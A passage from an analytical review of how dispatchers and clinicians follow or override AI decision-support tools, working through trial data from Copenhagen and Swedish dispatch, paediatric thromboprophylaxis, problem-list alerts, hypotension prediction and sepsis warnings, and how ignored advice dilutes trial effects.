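That seems likely, but it depends on how many of the patients would have survived. If recognising an arrest raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, one additional survivor would require about 560 extra responses (28 ÷ 0.05). Copenhagen would have sent about three more full responses a day, increasing the number of ambulances it dispatched with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Many cities might accept that increase, but C rises when few vehicles are free, so an override that is mistaken on a quiet morning may be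 justified on a busy night.

The 3.4% average also covers very different calls. If the dispatcher can hear the patient talking, the chance of cardiac arrest is close to zero and she should ignore the alert. If the caller can't say whether the patient is breathing, the chance is probably well above 3.4%. A dispatcher who followed every alert would treat both calls the same way.

Dispatchers can also ask again whether the patient is breathing. This takes only a few seconds, so almost every alert would justify it, including many that would not justify sending a full response. A dispatcher who asks again and then declines to send a physician has often made a sound decision. Dismissing an alert without asking is much harder to defend, unless the dispatcher has just heard a clear answer.

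### The Swedish overrides

Following the Swedish ranking was no more burdensome than ignoring it, so the threshold for following it is simpler. The dispatcher should follow the ranking whenever the patient it puts first is more likely to be the sickest than the patient she would choose.

By this standard her overrides were often mistaken. Spangler and colleagues estimated that full compliance would have raised the share of correct decisions from 68.3% to 72.2%. Dispatchers overrode the ranking in 19.1% of situations, and full compliance would have changed only those, so the whole difference comes from them:

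(72.2 − 68.3) ÷ 0.191 ≈ 20 percentage points

When dispatchers overrode the model, they were right about 20 percentage points less often than the model would have been. This estimate comes from only about 126 overrides, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 36 points.

Many of the overrides were still justified. If each situation involved two patients, and their scores were tied about as often as in the whole trial, the 20 points correspond to roughly 69 mistaken overrides, 43 justified ones and 14 that made no difference.

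The colour of the mark on the screen seems to have separated the costly overrides from the harmless ones. Spangler and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every red (high-confidence) mark but had continued to use their own judgement on orange ones. Accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost as high as with full compliance. Combining this with the published compliance rates gives the following estimates:

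| Mark | Overrides | How much worse than the model dispatchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Red | About 52 | About 44 points |
| Orange | About 74 | About 4 points |

Overriding an orange mark was therefore right about half the time, while overriding a red one was usually a mistake. The dispatchers overrode both colours at nearly the same rate. The groups are small and nobody planned this analysis in advance, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the colours is probably not just luck.

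Judging the decisions by NEWS, the points score for vital signs, may be somewhat unfair to the dispatchers. Spangler and colleagues chose the weights in the model's risk score so that the score would behave like NEWS, although the model did not predict NEWS directly. Compared with dispatchers, the model tended to favour patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and older people with general complaints. Breathing difficulty and fever raise NEWS directly. A dispatcher who sent the ambulance to someone in severe pain instead may have had a good reason that NEWS does not measure.

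The patients who waited also had their vital signs taken later. If some got worse during the wait, the delay made the dispatcher's decision look more mistaken than it was at the time.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers in both dispatch trials could check whether the advice was right even when dispatchers overrode it. The Danish registry lists cardiac arrests whether or not the dispatcher recognised them, and Swedish ambulance crews or hospital staff eventually measured the vital signs of nearly all the patients who had waited.

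Most hospitals can't do the same calculation, because staff see only the result of the decision they made. Suppose an alert warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis. The nurse calls a doctor, and the patient gets antibiotics and stays well. Either the alert was false or the treatment worked, and the record looks the same in both cases. If the nurse overrides the alert and the patient gets worse, the prediction was right, but calling the doctor might not have helped.

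Uneven testing makes the record more misleading, because a doctor who accepts an alert usually orders the tests that could confirm it, while a doctor who overrides it may order none. If an infection then clears up unnoticed, the hospital will count the alert as false, which makes overrides look more accurate than they were.

The first judgement is usually missing too, but randomly hiding some of the advice can partly make up for this. The Copenhagen recognition rates imply a relative AI reliance of about 27% (2.6 ÷ 9.5), though the true figure could be zero or about 70%. In Sweden, dispatchers disagreed with the model's choice 46.0% of the time without the ranking and 19.1% with it. Assuming the ranking never led them to reject a patient they would otherwise have picked, they gave way in about 58% of the cases where they would have disagreed without it. These figures are averages for a whole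 trial arm, so they can't show which individual overrides were mistaken.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that an investigator secretly alter the tool's advice so that it is wrong, then watch whether the user notices. The investigator then knows the right answer in advance. Hunter and colleagues count a user as over-reliant only if the user follows advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the investigator also needs some idea of how well users do without help.

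Dispatch centres could plant false information in simulated calls, though doing so in a real emergency call would be indefensible. Hunter and colleagues warn that people who fail a drill may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. A drill containing only planted errors would not reveal this, because anyone who rejected everything would pass.

### Algorithm aversion

In psychology, algorithm aversion means rejecting a tool whose advice would improve one's decisions. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists possible causes, including overconfidence, earlier errors by the machine, opacity and a general discomfort with automation.

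Low compliance alone doesn't show algorithm aversion. Copenhagen's dispatchers would have been right to reject most alerts whatever they thought of software. In Sweden, dispatchers followed the ranking four times out of five, and their overrides of red marks look more like misplaced confidence in particular cases than dislike of the tool.

A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* is a better candidate. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with a large language model and some with only their usual resources. Median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had the model gained very little from a tool that could apparently have helped them a great deal.

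The trial participants may have rejected good answers because they distrusted the model. They may also have received worse answers, for instance because they asked narrower questions than the researchers did. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be algorithm aversion.

### Automation bias

The opposite error is to accept a tool's advice despite evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the tool did not prompt them. A dispatcher who sends a physician to a false alarm only because of the alert makes an error of commission. If she stops listening for cardiac arrests because she trusts the software to flag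 them, she risks an error of omission. At 85% sensitivity, the Copenhagen software missed about one arrest in seven, so errors of omission could lead to deaths. To find these errors, researchers must also examine calls without alerts.

Physicians readily make errors of commission in experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study from a few years ago by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

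| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The differences between the columns somewhat overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone. The researchers also deliberately built up trust before presenting the errors.

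Newer experiments with language models have had similar results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, doctors switched to the model's answer far more often when it had a supporting citation, whether or not the answer was right. Without a citation, they switched to right answers 26 points more often than to wrong ones. With one, the difference was only 12 points, so they were worse at telling when the model was wrong.

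*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias when its advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI. It reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure must refer to odds, unless the professionals were right less than 10% of the time without AI.

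Experiments of this kind probably exaggerate how often wrong advice misleads doctors at work, because they contain so many planted errors and the doctors have no patient to examine. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a similar point about the study by Dratsch and colleagues. Evidence from real clinics is scarce, but one trial found no sign of copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment.

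That eases the worry that physicians copy the chatbot's text, but it does not show that they would catch its mistakes. If the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians, the notes would look alike whether or not anyone had relied on it.

### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

Asking staff how much they trust a tool is much easier than working out which of their overrides were justified, and their answers partly predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

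Some of those sources have little to do with what people think of the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk.

Trust and behaviour can also change separately. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. A researcher who had used only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

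Even a perfect questionnaire would not show whether people's overrides were justified. A dispatcher who rates the Copenhagen software 2 out of 7 may have noticed that most of its alerts are false, while one who rates it 6 may not have been paying attention. To judge whether either is well calibrated, researchers would need to compare her ratings of individual alerts with how often such alerts were correct.

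### Do reliance scores measure the right thing?

Sivaraman and colleagues think researchers have become too focused on measuring trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They call these measures a "trap", an acronym of the four, because a tool can help clinicians in ways that none of the measures capture.

One argument is that people rarely accept or reject advice outright. A doctor may adopt part of a recommended treatment, or get an idea from advice that she otherwise ignores. Another is that the AI's task is usually a small part of the clinician's job. Studies showing that a wrong AI diagnosis misleads doctors usually end once the doctor makes a diagnosis, but in a hospital the same wrong advice might lead the doctor to order another test and discover the real problem.

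This criticism applies well to the Copenhagen alerts. Suppose an alert prompts a dispatcher to ask again about breathing, and a clear answer leads her to decide, correctly, that there is no cardiac arrest. The alert influenced what she did and may have made her decision safer, but a compliance score would record only an override. If the second question reveals an arrest, a score based on her final decision would record compliance, even though it was the caller's answer that convinced her. Researchers would learn little from either score about how she used the software.

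The criticism applies less to the Swedish dispatchers. A dispatcher could send the ambulance to only one patient at a time, so she could not partly follow the ranking, and the tool was meant to help her choose that patient. Reliance scores showed, importantly, that dispatchers ignored the difference between red and orange marks. But the scores would not have captured the other apparent benefit, that dispatchers sent the ambulance sooner when they had the ranking.

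Good outcome measures can capture much of what reliance scores leave out. If the Copenhagen alerts had led dispatchers to ask better questions, the dispatchers should have recognised more cardiac arrests, however researchers classified their responses to the alerts. And if advice often prompts useful tests even when it is wrong, patients should do better in the arm with the tool. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep using reliance scores, but with more realistic tasks, and to measure whether the tool helps clinicians reach their actual goals.

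The existing experiments are far from that. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay participants and 7 used a simulated AI. A crowd worker who accepts wrong advice about a hotel review loses only a few cents, so it is hard to know how much her behaviour reveals about that of a dispatcher handling an emergency call.

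## Hospital trials that recorded whether staff acted on the model

A few hospital trials of prediction tools have recorded uptake, the share of alerts or recommendations that staff acted on. Investigators tend to blame low uptake when such a trial finds no benefit, but the published figures from two large trials, one on blood clots in children and one on diagnoses missing from patients' records, are evidence against that explanation.

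### Blood clots in a children's hospital

Children in hospital sometimes develop clots in their veins. A blood thinner at low doses can prevent clots but may cause bleeding, so doctors have to choose which children should get it. In the CLOT trial, reported in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, Walker, French and colleagues (2023) tested a model meant to help with this choice at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital in Nashville. Every day, the model estimated each patient's risk of a clot from data already in the electronic record.

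A computer randomly assigned 17,838 admissions to the model or to usual care. In the model group, a haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) read the chart when a patient's estimated risk reached 2.5%. If she saw no reason against a blood thinner, she recommended one to the patient's doctors, in person or by telephone.

The doctors followed 74 of the 287 recommendations (25.8%). Among patients who were not already on blood thinners, clots occurred in 77 of 8,717 admissions in the intervention arm (0.9%) and 58 of 8,710 in the control arm (0.7%), a difference that was not significant (P = 0.10). Walker and colleagues think the tool failed to reduce clots mainly because doctors so rarely followed its recommendations.

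But most of the admissions that the model flagged never led to a recommendation:

| Flagged admissions in the intervention arm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the chart, because reviews took place only on weekdays | 484 | 49.7% |
| The haematologist decided against a blood thinner | 203 | 20.8% |
| The haematologist recommended one and the doctors declined | 213 | 21.9% |
| The haematologist recommended one and the doctors started it | 74 | 7.6% |
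| Total | 974 | 100% |

Only nine of the 77 clots in the intervention arm occurred in the 213 admissions where doctors declined the recommendation. If they had accepted every recommendation and the drug had prevented all nine clots, the intervention arm would still have had 68, ten more than the control arm. Preventing them would have lowered the rate by about 1 per 1,000 admissions, while the investigators had designed the trial to detect a fall of about 4 per 1,000.

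Another 55 clots occurred during flagged admissions that led to no recommendation. Some of those patients could not safely have taken a blood thinner, but weekend chart reviews might have helped others.

The refusals are also weak evidence about trust in the model, because the doctors never saw its risk estimate. They heard the advice from a colleague who, if asked, would explain which of the patient's characteristics had raised the risk. The reasons they gave for declining included that the patient was about to go home, that they expected to remove a central line (a tube in a large vein, which can cause clots) within a day, and that another specialist had advised against treatment. Several teams also worried about bleeding.

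Some of these refusals may well have been right. In the control arm, the model flagged 932 admissions and 50 of those patients developed a clot, a positive predictive value of 5.4%. None of the 74 patients who started a blood thinner on the haematologist's advice had a major bleed, and three had minor ones, but 74 patients are too few to rule out a major-bleed rate of up to about 4%. Walker and colleagues also cite earlier studies suggesting that the risk is low, and they may be correct. Even so, a doctor who decides that a 5% chance of a clot doesn't justify giving a child a blood thinner isn't obviously showing algorithm aversion.

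### Diagnoses missing from the record

American hospitals and clinics keep a "problem list" of each patient's diagnoses, and it is often incomplete. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (Wright, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that suggested missing diagnoses. The trial ran in four health systems in 2016 and 2017. Its algorithms inferred 12 heart, lung and blood conditions from information such as test results and prescriptions. Two systems used the alerts only in outpatient clinics, one only for hospital inpatients, and one for both. The investigators randomised clinicians, not patients.

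Clinicians in the intervention arm added a diagnosis in 63,777 of 288,832 opportunities (22.1%). In the control arm, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not display it, and clinicians added 2.3% of the missing diagnoses. The alerts therefore raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. Acceptance of the alerts ranged from 9.3% for heart attacks to 32.6% for high blood lipids such as cholesterol.

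An acceptance rate of 22.1% is not especially low for this kind of alert. *Automated Diagnosis Alerts to Enhance Problem List Completeness* (Shrestha, Del Vecchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at two hospitals accepted 9.87% of 20,577 similar alerts, though that study was not randomised.

Fuller problem lists did not lead to better care at the Boston health system, the only one where Wright and colleagues checked. Patients in the two arms were about equally likely to get the recommended tests and drugs, and to have their blood pressure and cholesterol under control. No difference was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

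This finding is fairly precise. Among about 60,000 patients with high lipids, 37.4% had a cholesterol test in the intervention arm and 37.1% in the control arm. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, although it is slightly too narrow because it ignores that each clinician treated many patients. Across the four health systems, clinicians had added this diagnosis ten times as often with the alerts (32.6% against 3.2%). If a complete list of diagnoses did much for patients' care, there should have been some improvement here.

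Wright and colleagues suggest that the link between the problem list and the quality of care may be weak. They also point out that many gaps remained in the list, and that their measures may not capture quality very well. Another of their explanations is that other software in the Boston system used the list to recommend treatment, and clinicians often declined those recommendations too. If clinicians accept a fifth of the alerts about diagnoses and then a fifth of the alerts about treatment, only one patient in 25 benefits.

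The researchers had expected clinicians to accept more of the alerts, because a chart review before the trial had found most of them correct. They did not establish why clinicians declined, but suggest that some did not read the alerts, did not see the problem list as their responsibility, or were tired of alerts in general.

### Three trials of one blood-pressure index

Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with worse outcomes, so anaesthetists try to prevent it. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial tool, analyses the pressure wave in a patient's artery and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the pressure is to fall too low. Randomised trials of the index have had opposite results.

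HYPE, a Dutch trial from 2020 with 68 patients, found a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* gives the median time with low blood pressure as 8.0 minutes per patient with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), a review of 54 randomised trials, reports the same result as a time-weighted average of 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it. This measure combines how far the pressure fell below the limit with how long it stayed there.

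Maheshwari and colleagues found no such benefit in a pilot trial published the same year. According to Research Square, a platform for preprints and research summaries, the Cleveland Clinic study included 214 patients having surgery other than heart surgery and set the alert at a score of 85. The median difference in low blood pressure between the arms was zero (P = 0.76). Clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts. The researchers attributed this to short warning times, a complicated treatment plan, or clinicians ignoring the alert, and said they would use a lower alert threshold and simpler instructions in future.

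Only one of those three explanations involves trust. Even an anaesthetist who believes every alert can't prevent a fall in blood pressure that begins a few seconds later, and a complicated plan takes time to follow however much she trusts the score.

HYPE's headline figures measure blood pressure, not how many warnings led to treatment, so they can't show whether the trial succeeded because staff acted on the warnings. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index* (2021) reports a third trial, with 99 patients, in which the protocol called for treatment whenever the score reached 85. The time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. This fits the idea that firm instructions help, but acting on more warnings also meant that patients in the intervention arm spent more time with high blood pressure and received more of a drug that raises it.

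The index itself may also be part of the problem. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, note that researchers dispute the reliability of earlier validation studies and that it is unclear whether ordinary blood pressure readings could do the same job. If they could, an anaesthetist watching the usual monitor would already have most of the information the index provides, and a trial might find no benefit even with full compliance.

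### Trials in which advice changed care

Tools can help even when staff follow only about half of the advice. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Ismail, Sauriasari and colleagues, 2026) describes an American trial by Samal and colleagues (2024) that randomised 2,026 patients with chronic kidney disease in groups. Software in the electronic record gave advice on treating high blood pressure. Clinicians' actions matched the advice in 49.9% of cases in the intervention arm and 34.6% in the control arm. Systolic pressure, the higher figure in a blood pressure reading, fell by 14.6 mmHg with the tool and 11.7 mmHg without it (P = 0.005).

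Both measures need the control arm for comparison. The 49.9% is only a rate of agreement, and the tool's influence is the difference between the arms, about 15 percentage points. Without the control arm, the tool would have seemed to lower blood pressure by 14.6 mmHg, five times its apparent effect of 2.9 mmHg.

In some trials, the main outcome is something staff do. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe one such trial by Manz and colleagues (2023), with 20,506 American patients, in which a model prompted cancer clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their illness. The rate of documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.62, well below the 4.4 that these percentages imply, so part of the rise probably had other causes.

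Trials of sepsis warnings often measure how soon patients get antibiotics, which depends on what staff do as well as on the warning. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* covers two randomised trials in which warnings sped up treatment. One included 598 emergency patients with sepsis. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when the software raised a flag and notified a pharmacist, and 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the intervention group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks (a median of 24.1 against 22.5). A doctor who ignored the flag might still have heard about the patient from the pharmacist.

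The other trial analysed 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. With the warning, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it (P = 0.04). The warning therefore sped up treatment for about a fifth of the patients who would otherwise have waited longer than an hour (8.3 ÷ 39.9). That share is close to the uptake in the trials by Walker and colleagues and by Wright and colleagues, but in this trial it was enough to produce a statistically significant result.

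| Trial | Staff acted on the advice | Same action without the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | 25.8% | No directly comparable figure | No fewer clots |
| Wright and colleagues | 22.1% | 2.3% | No better care |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | About 50% | No directly comparable figure | No less low blood pressure |
| Samal and colleagues | 49.9% | 34.6% | Lower blood pressure |
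| Manz and colleagues | 13.5% | 3.4% | More conversations |

The successful trials did not consistently have higher uptake than the unsuccessful ones. The Samal and Maheshwari trials recorded about the same rate but got different results, and the trial with the lowest rate succeeded by its own measure. However, the percentages count different kinds of decisions, and declining a blood thinner for a child is much more serious than closing a pop-up about a missing diagnosis.

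Evidence on warnings about sepsis and sudden deterioration is thin for the number of such tools. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis warnings in emergency care measured patients' outcomes or treatment. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, researchers do not consistently describe who receives a warning and what should happen next. More evidence on deterioration may come from a trial in several hospitals, whose protocol Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. Its results will be much easier to interpret if the investigators also report what ward staff did after each warning.

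### What the reviews make of low uptake

Of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, 40 had positive results, nine were neutral, four were mixed and one was negative. Among tools that predict events or recommend decisions, they found that those with neutral or limited results interrupted staff with an alert or gave them an extra risk score, and could help only if staff responded. Tools that were part of the normal workflow did better.

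This pattern is plausible but doesn't separate the successes from the failures very well. The index in HYPE also gave a warning that an anaesthetist had to act on, yet Ceccarelli and colleagues count that trial as positive. The prompts in the trial by Manz and colleagues needed a response too. One of the most impressive results for a tool built into the workflow, a 38% reduction in deaths among patients with pneumonia, comes from a trial that the reviewers rated at high risk of bias.

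Ceccarelli and colleagues link five trials to low uptake or alert fatigue. One is the Copenhagen dispatch trial, and the evidence for the other four is mixed:

- **Missing diagnoses.** Wright and colleagues did record low acceptance, but it probably isn't the main reason that care failed to improve.
- **Childhood asthma.** Doctors with the tool spent 3.5 minutes reviewing a patient's chart, compared with 11.3 minutes without it, although the children had no fewer asthma attacks. Doctors who saved that much time were evidently using the tool.
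- **Complications after surgery.** Clinicians predicted which patients would die or suffer kidney injury, with or without a model's risk scores, and the scores did not significantly improve their predictions. Alert fatigue is an odd explanation when the tool supplied scores for a prediction that clinicians were already making.
- **HPV vaccination.** The share of patients who completed the vaccine course was 2.3% with the tool and 2.2% without it. These figures don't show whether staff ignored the advice or whether patients did not want the vaccine.

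Ismail and colleagues found that compliance with tools used in kidney disease ranged from 17% to 74% across 20 trials. They attribute the low rates to alert fatigue, lack of time, and uncertainty about how the software worked and how to override it. Many of the tools were not opaque, since they followed fixed rules that a doctor could have read, but clinicians can fail to understand even a simple tool if nobody explains it.

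The tools and decisions varied too much for the range of 17% to 74% to serve as a general estimate of how often doctors comply. One of the 20 studies only assessed how well a model predicted outcomes, without giving clinicians a tool. Results also varied widely. In the four trials that Ismail and colleagues could combine, patients were on average 1.76 times as likely to get an appropriate dose when clinicians had the tool. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from 0.75 to 4.14. A hospital that introduced such a tool could see a large improvement or a decline.

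*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies of AI tools in primary care, six of them randomised. Results varied, and the reviewers concluded that the studies were too dissimilar and had measured too little to explain why. It is therefore unclear whether the tools without an effect had poor models or users who ignored them.

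In one of those trials, a model searched health records for signs of dementia and flagged patients to their doctors. The flags did not increase new diagnoses (10.3% with the flag and 12.4% without) or diagnostic assessments (27.8% and 29%). The tool therefore failed before any assessment took place, but it is hard to tell why. Doctors may have overlooked the flags, distrusted them, or known their patients well enough to see that the flags were wrong. When the researchers combined the flag with a questionnaire for patients, new diagnoses rose to 15.4%. The questionnaire may have made the flag more convincing or simply provided better information.

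### How often investigators measured distrust

In every trial where investigators used low uptake to explain a disappointing result, they at most inferred distrust. Walker and colleagues recorded why doctors declined but did not ask how much the doctors trusted the model. Wright and colleagues could only suggest reasons, and Maheshwari and colleagues presented their explanations as presumptions. In the Copenhagen dispatch trial, the investigators inferred a lack of confidence from what dispatchers did.

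Investigators often publish little about the staff. *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems* (Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek, 2024) reviewed 19 studies that measured patient outcomes. It found a description of the intended users in 12 and information about training for nine. For at least six of those nine, including HYPE, the cited source is personal communication with the researchers. HYPE's staff had a demonstration of the software, while clinicians in another trial had two days of training and weekly supervision. Such differences could easily affect uptake, and readers of the published results might never learn of them.

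Changing when and how staff see a tool's output can help show why they ignore it. Wright and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an algorithm listed patients who might have had their spleen removed, and hospitals needed doctors to confirm this in the record. Paying junior doctors $1.45 per chart to check the list worked at least twice as well as showing clinicians an alert while they were seeing patients. The paid review gave doctors a reason to check and a separate time to do it, but didn't make the algorithm more accurate or easier to understand. This suggests that many of the clinicians who passed over the alert were busy rather than distrustful.

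## How reliance and overrides bias trial results

When staff ignore a useful tool, a trial finds a smaller benefit than the tool could have had. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the arms as randomised, still correctly measures what happens when a hospital or dispatch centre offers the tool to staff like these. It includes the effect of overrides, and a manager who is thinking of buying the tool should want it to.

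The bias arises when people use the same result to judge what the tool could do if staff used it. For example, the Copenhagen trial doesn't show that software can't help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. But a disappointing tool may not have worked even with more cooperative staff. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often the tool changed a decision and how much good the changes did.

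### How ignored advice dilutes the effect

Showing staff a tool's output changes some of their decisions and leaves the others as they would have been anyway. The unchanged decisions turn out the same in both arms, so they add nothing to the difference between the arms. It follows that:

intention-to-treat effect = share of decisions changed × average effect among changed decisions

In the Swedish trial, dispatchers chose the model's patient 80.9% of the time with the ranking and 54.0% without it, so the ranking changed about 26.9% of decisions. The share of correct decisions rose by 5.8 percentage points. The effect among the changed decisions is therefore:

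5.8 ÷ 0.269 ≈ 22 percentage points

When the ranking changed a dispatcher's choice, the new choice was correct about 22 percentage points more often than the old one would have been. This estimate is as uncertain as the main result, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 41 points.

The ranking also made some decisions worse. It changed roughly 178 of the 660 decisions in the intervention arm. If each situation involved two patients and ties were as common as in the whole trial, about 98 of those changes corrected a mistake, 60 introduced one and 20 made no difference.

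In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define a similar effect for trials of algorithmic advice. It covers cases where a person working alone would have disagreed with the algorithm but follows it after seeing its recommendation.

The division gives the right answer if the output affects the result only by changing the decision. This condition nearly holds in the Swedish trial, where the outcome was whether the right patient got the first ambulance. Dispatchers who had the ranking also sent the ambulance a minute or two sooner, but that is unlikely to have changed anyone's vital signs much.

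The ranking must also never have driven dispatchers away from the model's patient. If it led them to choose that patient in 30% of situations and to choose someone else in 3%, the arms would differ by 27 points, even though the ranking had changed 33% of decisions. Finally, the ranking must not have influenced the control arm, which is harder to check.

The same division is uninformative for Copenhagen because Blomberg and colleagues analysed only calls about actual cardiac arrests. The alerts changed about 2.6% of decisions, and every change was an improvement by definition, since it led a dispatcher to recognise a real arrest.

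Dilution would matter greatly in a repeat of the Copenhagen trial that measured survival. Suppose alerts lead dispatchers to recognise an extra 2.6% of arrests, and recognition raises a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Overall survival would rise by only 0.13 percentage points. If 10% of patients survive without alerts, a trial would need about 1.7 million arrests for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The Copenhagen software processed calls for 1,110 arrests in sixteen months.

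### What dilution does to the sample size

The number of cases a trial needs depends on the square of the effect. If the tool changes half as many decisions, the effect halves and the trial needs about four times as many cases. For comparing two percentages with 80% power, the usual formula is:

cases per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of correct decisions without and with the tool. Starting from the 62.5% in the Swedish control arm, the formula gives:

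| Share of decisions changed | Gain in correct decisions | Situations needed in both arms together |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (dispatchers never override) | 9.7 points | About 730 |
| 27% (as in the trial) | 5.8 points | About 2,100 |
| 13.5% | 2.9 points | About 8,600 |
| 6.7% | 1.45 points | About 35,000 |

The Swedish trial took almost four years to collect 1,245 usable situations. It would have had little chance of detecting an effect if uptake had been half as high.

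Investigators can easily forget about dilution when they plan a trial. Spangler and colleagues expected a 5-point gain, which was the difference between dispatchers' accuracy in the pilot study and the model's accuracy in simulated pairs of patients. They planned the trial as if dispatchers would always follow the ranking, much as Blomberg and colleagues did with the alerts in Copenhagen.

In practice, Swedish dispatchers followed the ranking in about 58% of the situations where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. At that rate, the expected gain of 5 points shrinks to 2.9, and a trial would need about 8,100 situations to detect it.

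The actual gain came close to the forecast partly because the forecast was wrong in two other ways, so the match is weaker support for the result than it seems. Unaided dispatchers did worse than in the pilot study (62.5% against 65.3%), and the model did better than in the simulation (72.2% against 70.3%). The possible gain was therefore 9.7 points instead of 5, and dispatchers achieved about 60% of it.

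### How much of the possible gain staff achieved

The same calculation for Copenhagen gives 27%, since alerts raised recognition by 2.6 points out of a possible 9.5. The difference between the two percentages does not necessarily show how much more the Swedish dispatchers trusted their tool.

The data are much too limited for that. The Copenhagen figure has a confidence interval from about −17% to 72%. The Swedish interval runs from about 11% to 74%, even if the 3.9 points that dispatchers lost by overriding the model are treated as exact. The percentages also have different meanings. In Copenhagen, "100%" means recognising every arrest that the software flagged, with no allowance for false alerts, while in Sweden it means doing exactly as well as a model that was often wrong.

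In the Swedish trial, dispatchers accepted about 58% of the advice they would have disagreed with and got about 60% of the possible benefit. If they had been good at spotting the model's mistakes, they would have got a much larger share of the benefit than of the advice. The model's advantage was about 22 points where they accepted its advice and about 20 points where they overrode it, so they seem to have chosen which advice to accept almost without regard to whether it was right. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that accepting more of the advice would have helped about as much, on average, as the advice they did accept.

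### Why followed and ignored alerts are not comparable

A hospital without a control arm may try to measure a tool's effect by comparing patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they ignored. This comparison is usually misleading because staff don't choose which alerts to follow at random.

In 2023, Inha University Hospital in South Korea used DeepCARS, a commercial model that takes four vital signs and estimates a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided the 2,906 admissions that triggered an alert by whether staff then reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours. Admissions where they did counted as "guided" by the model, and the rest counted as "usual care".

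| | Staff responded within 24 hours | Staff did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |
| Deaths in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) |
| Average age | 73.0 | 75.1 |
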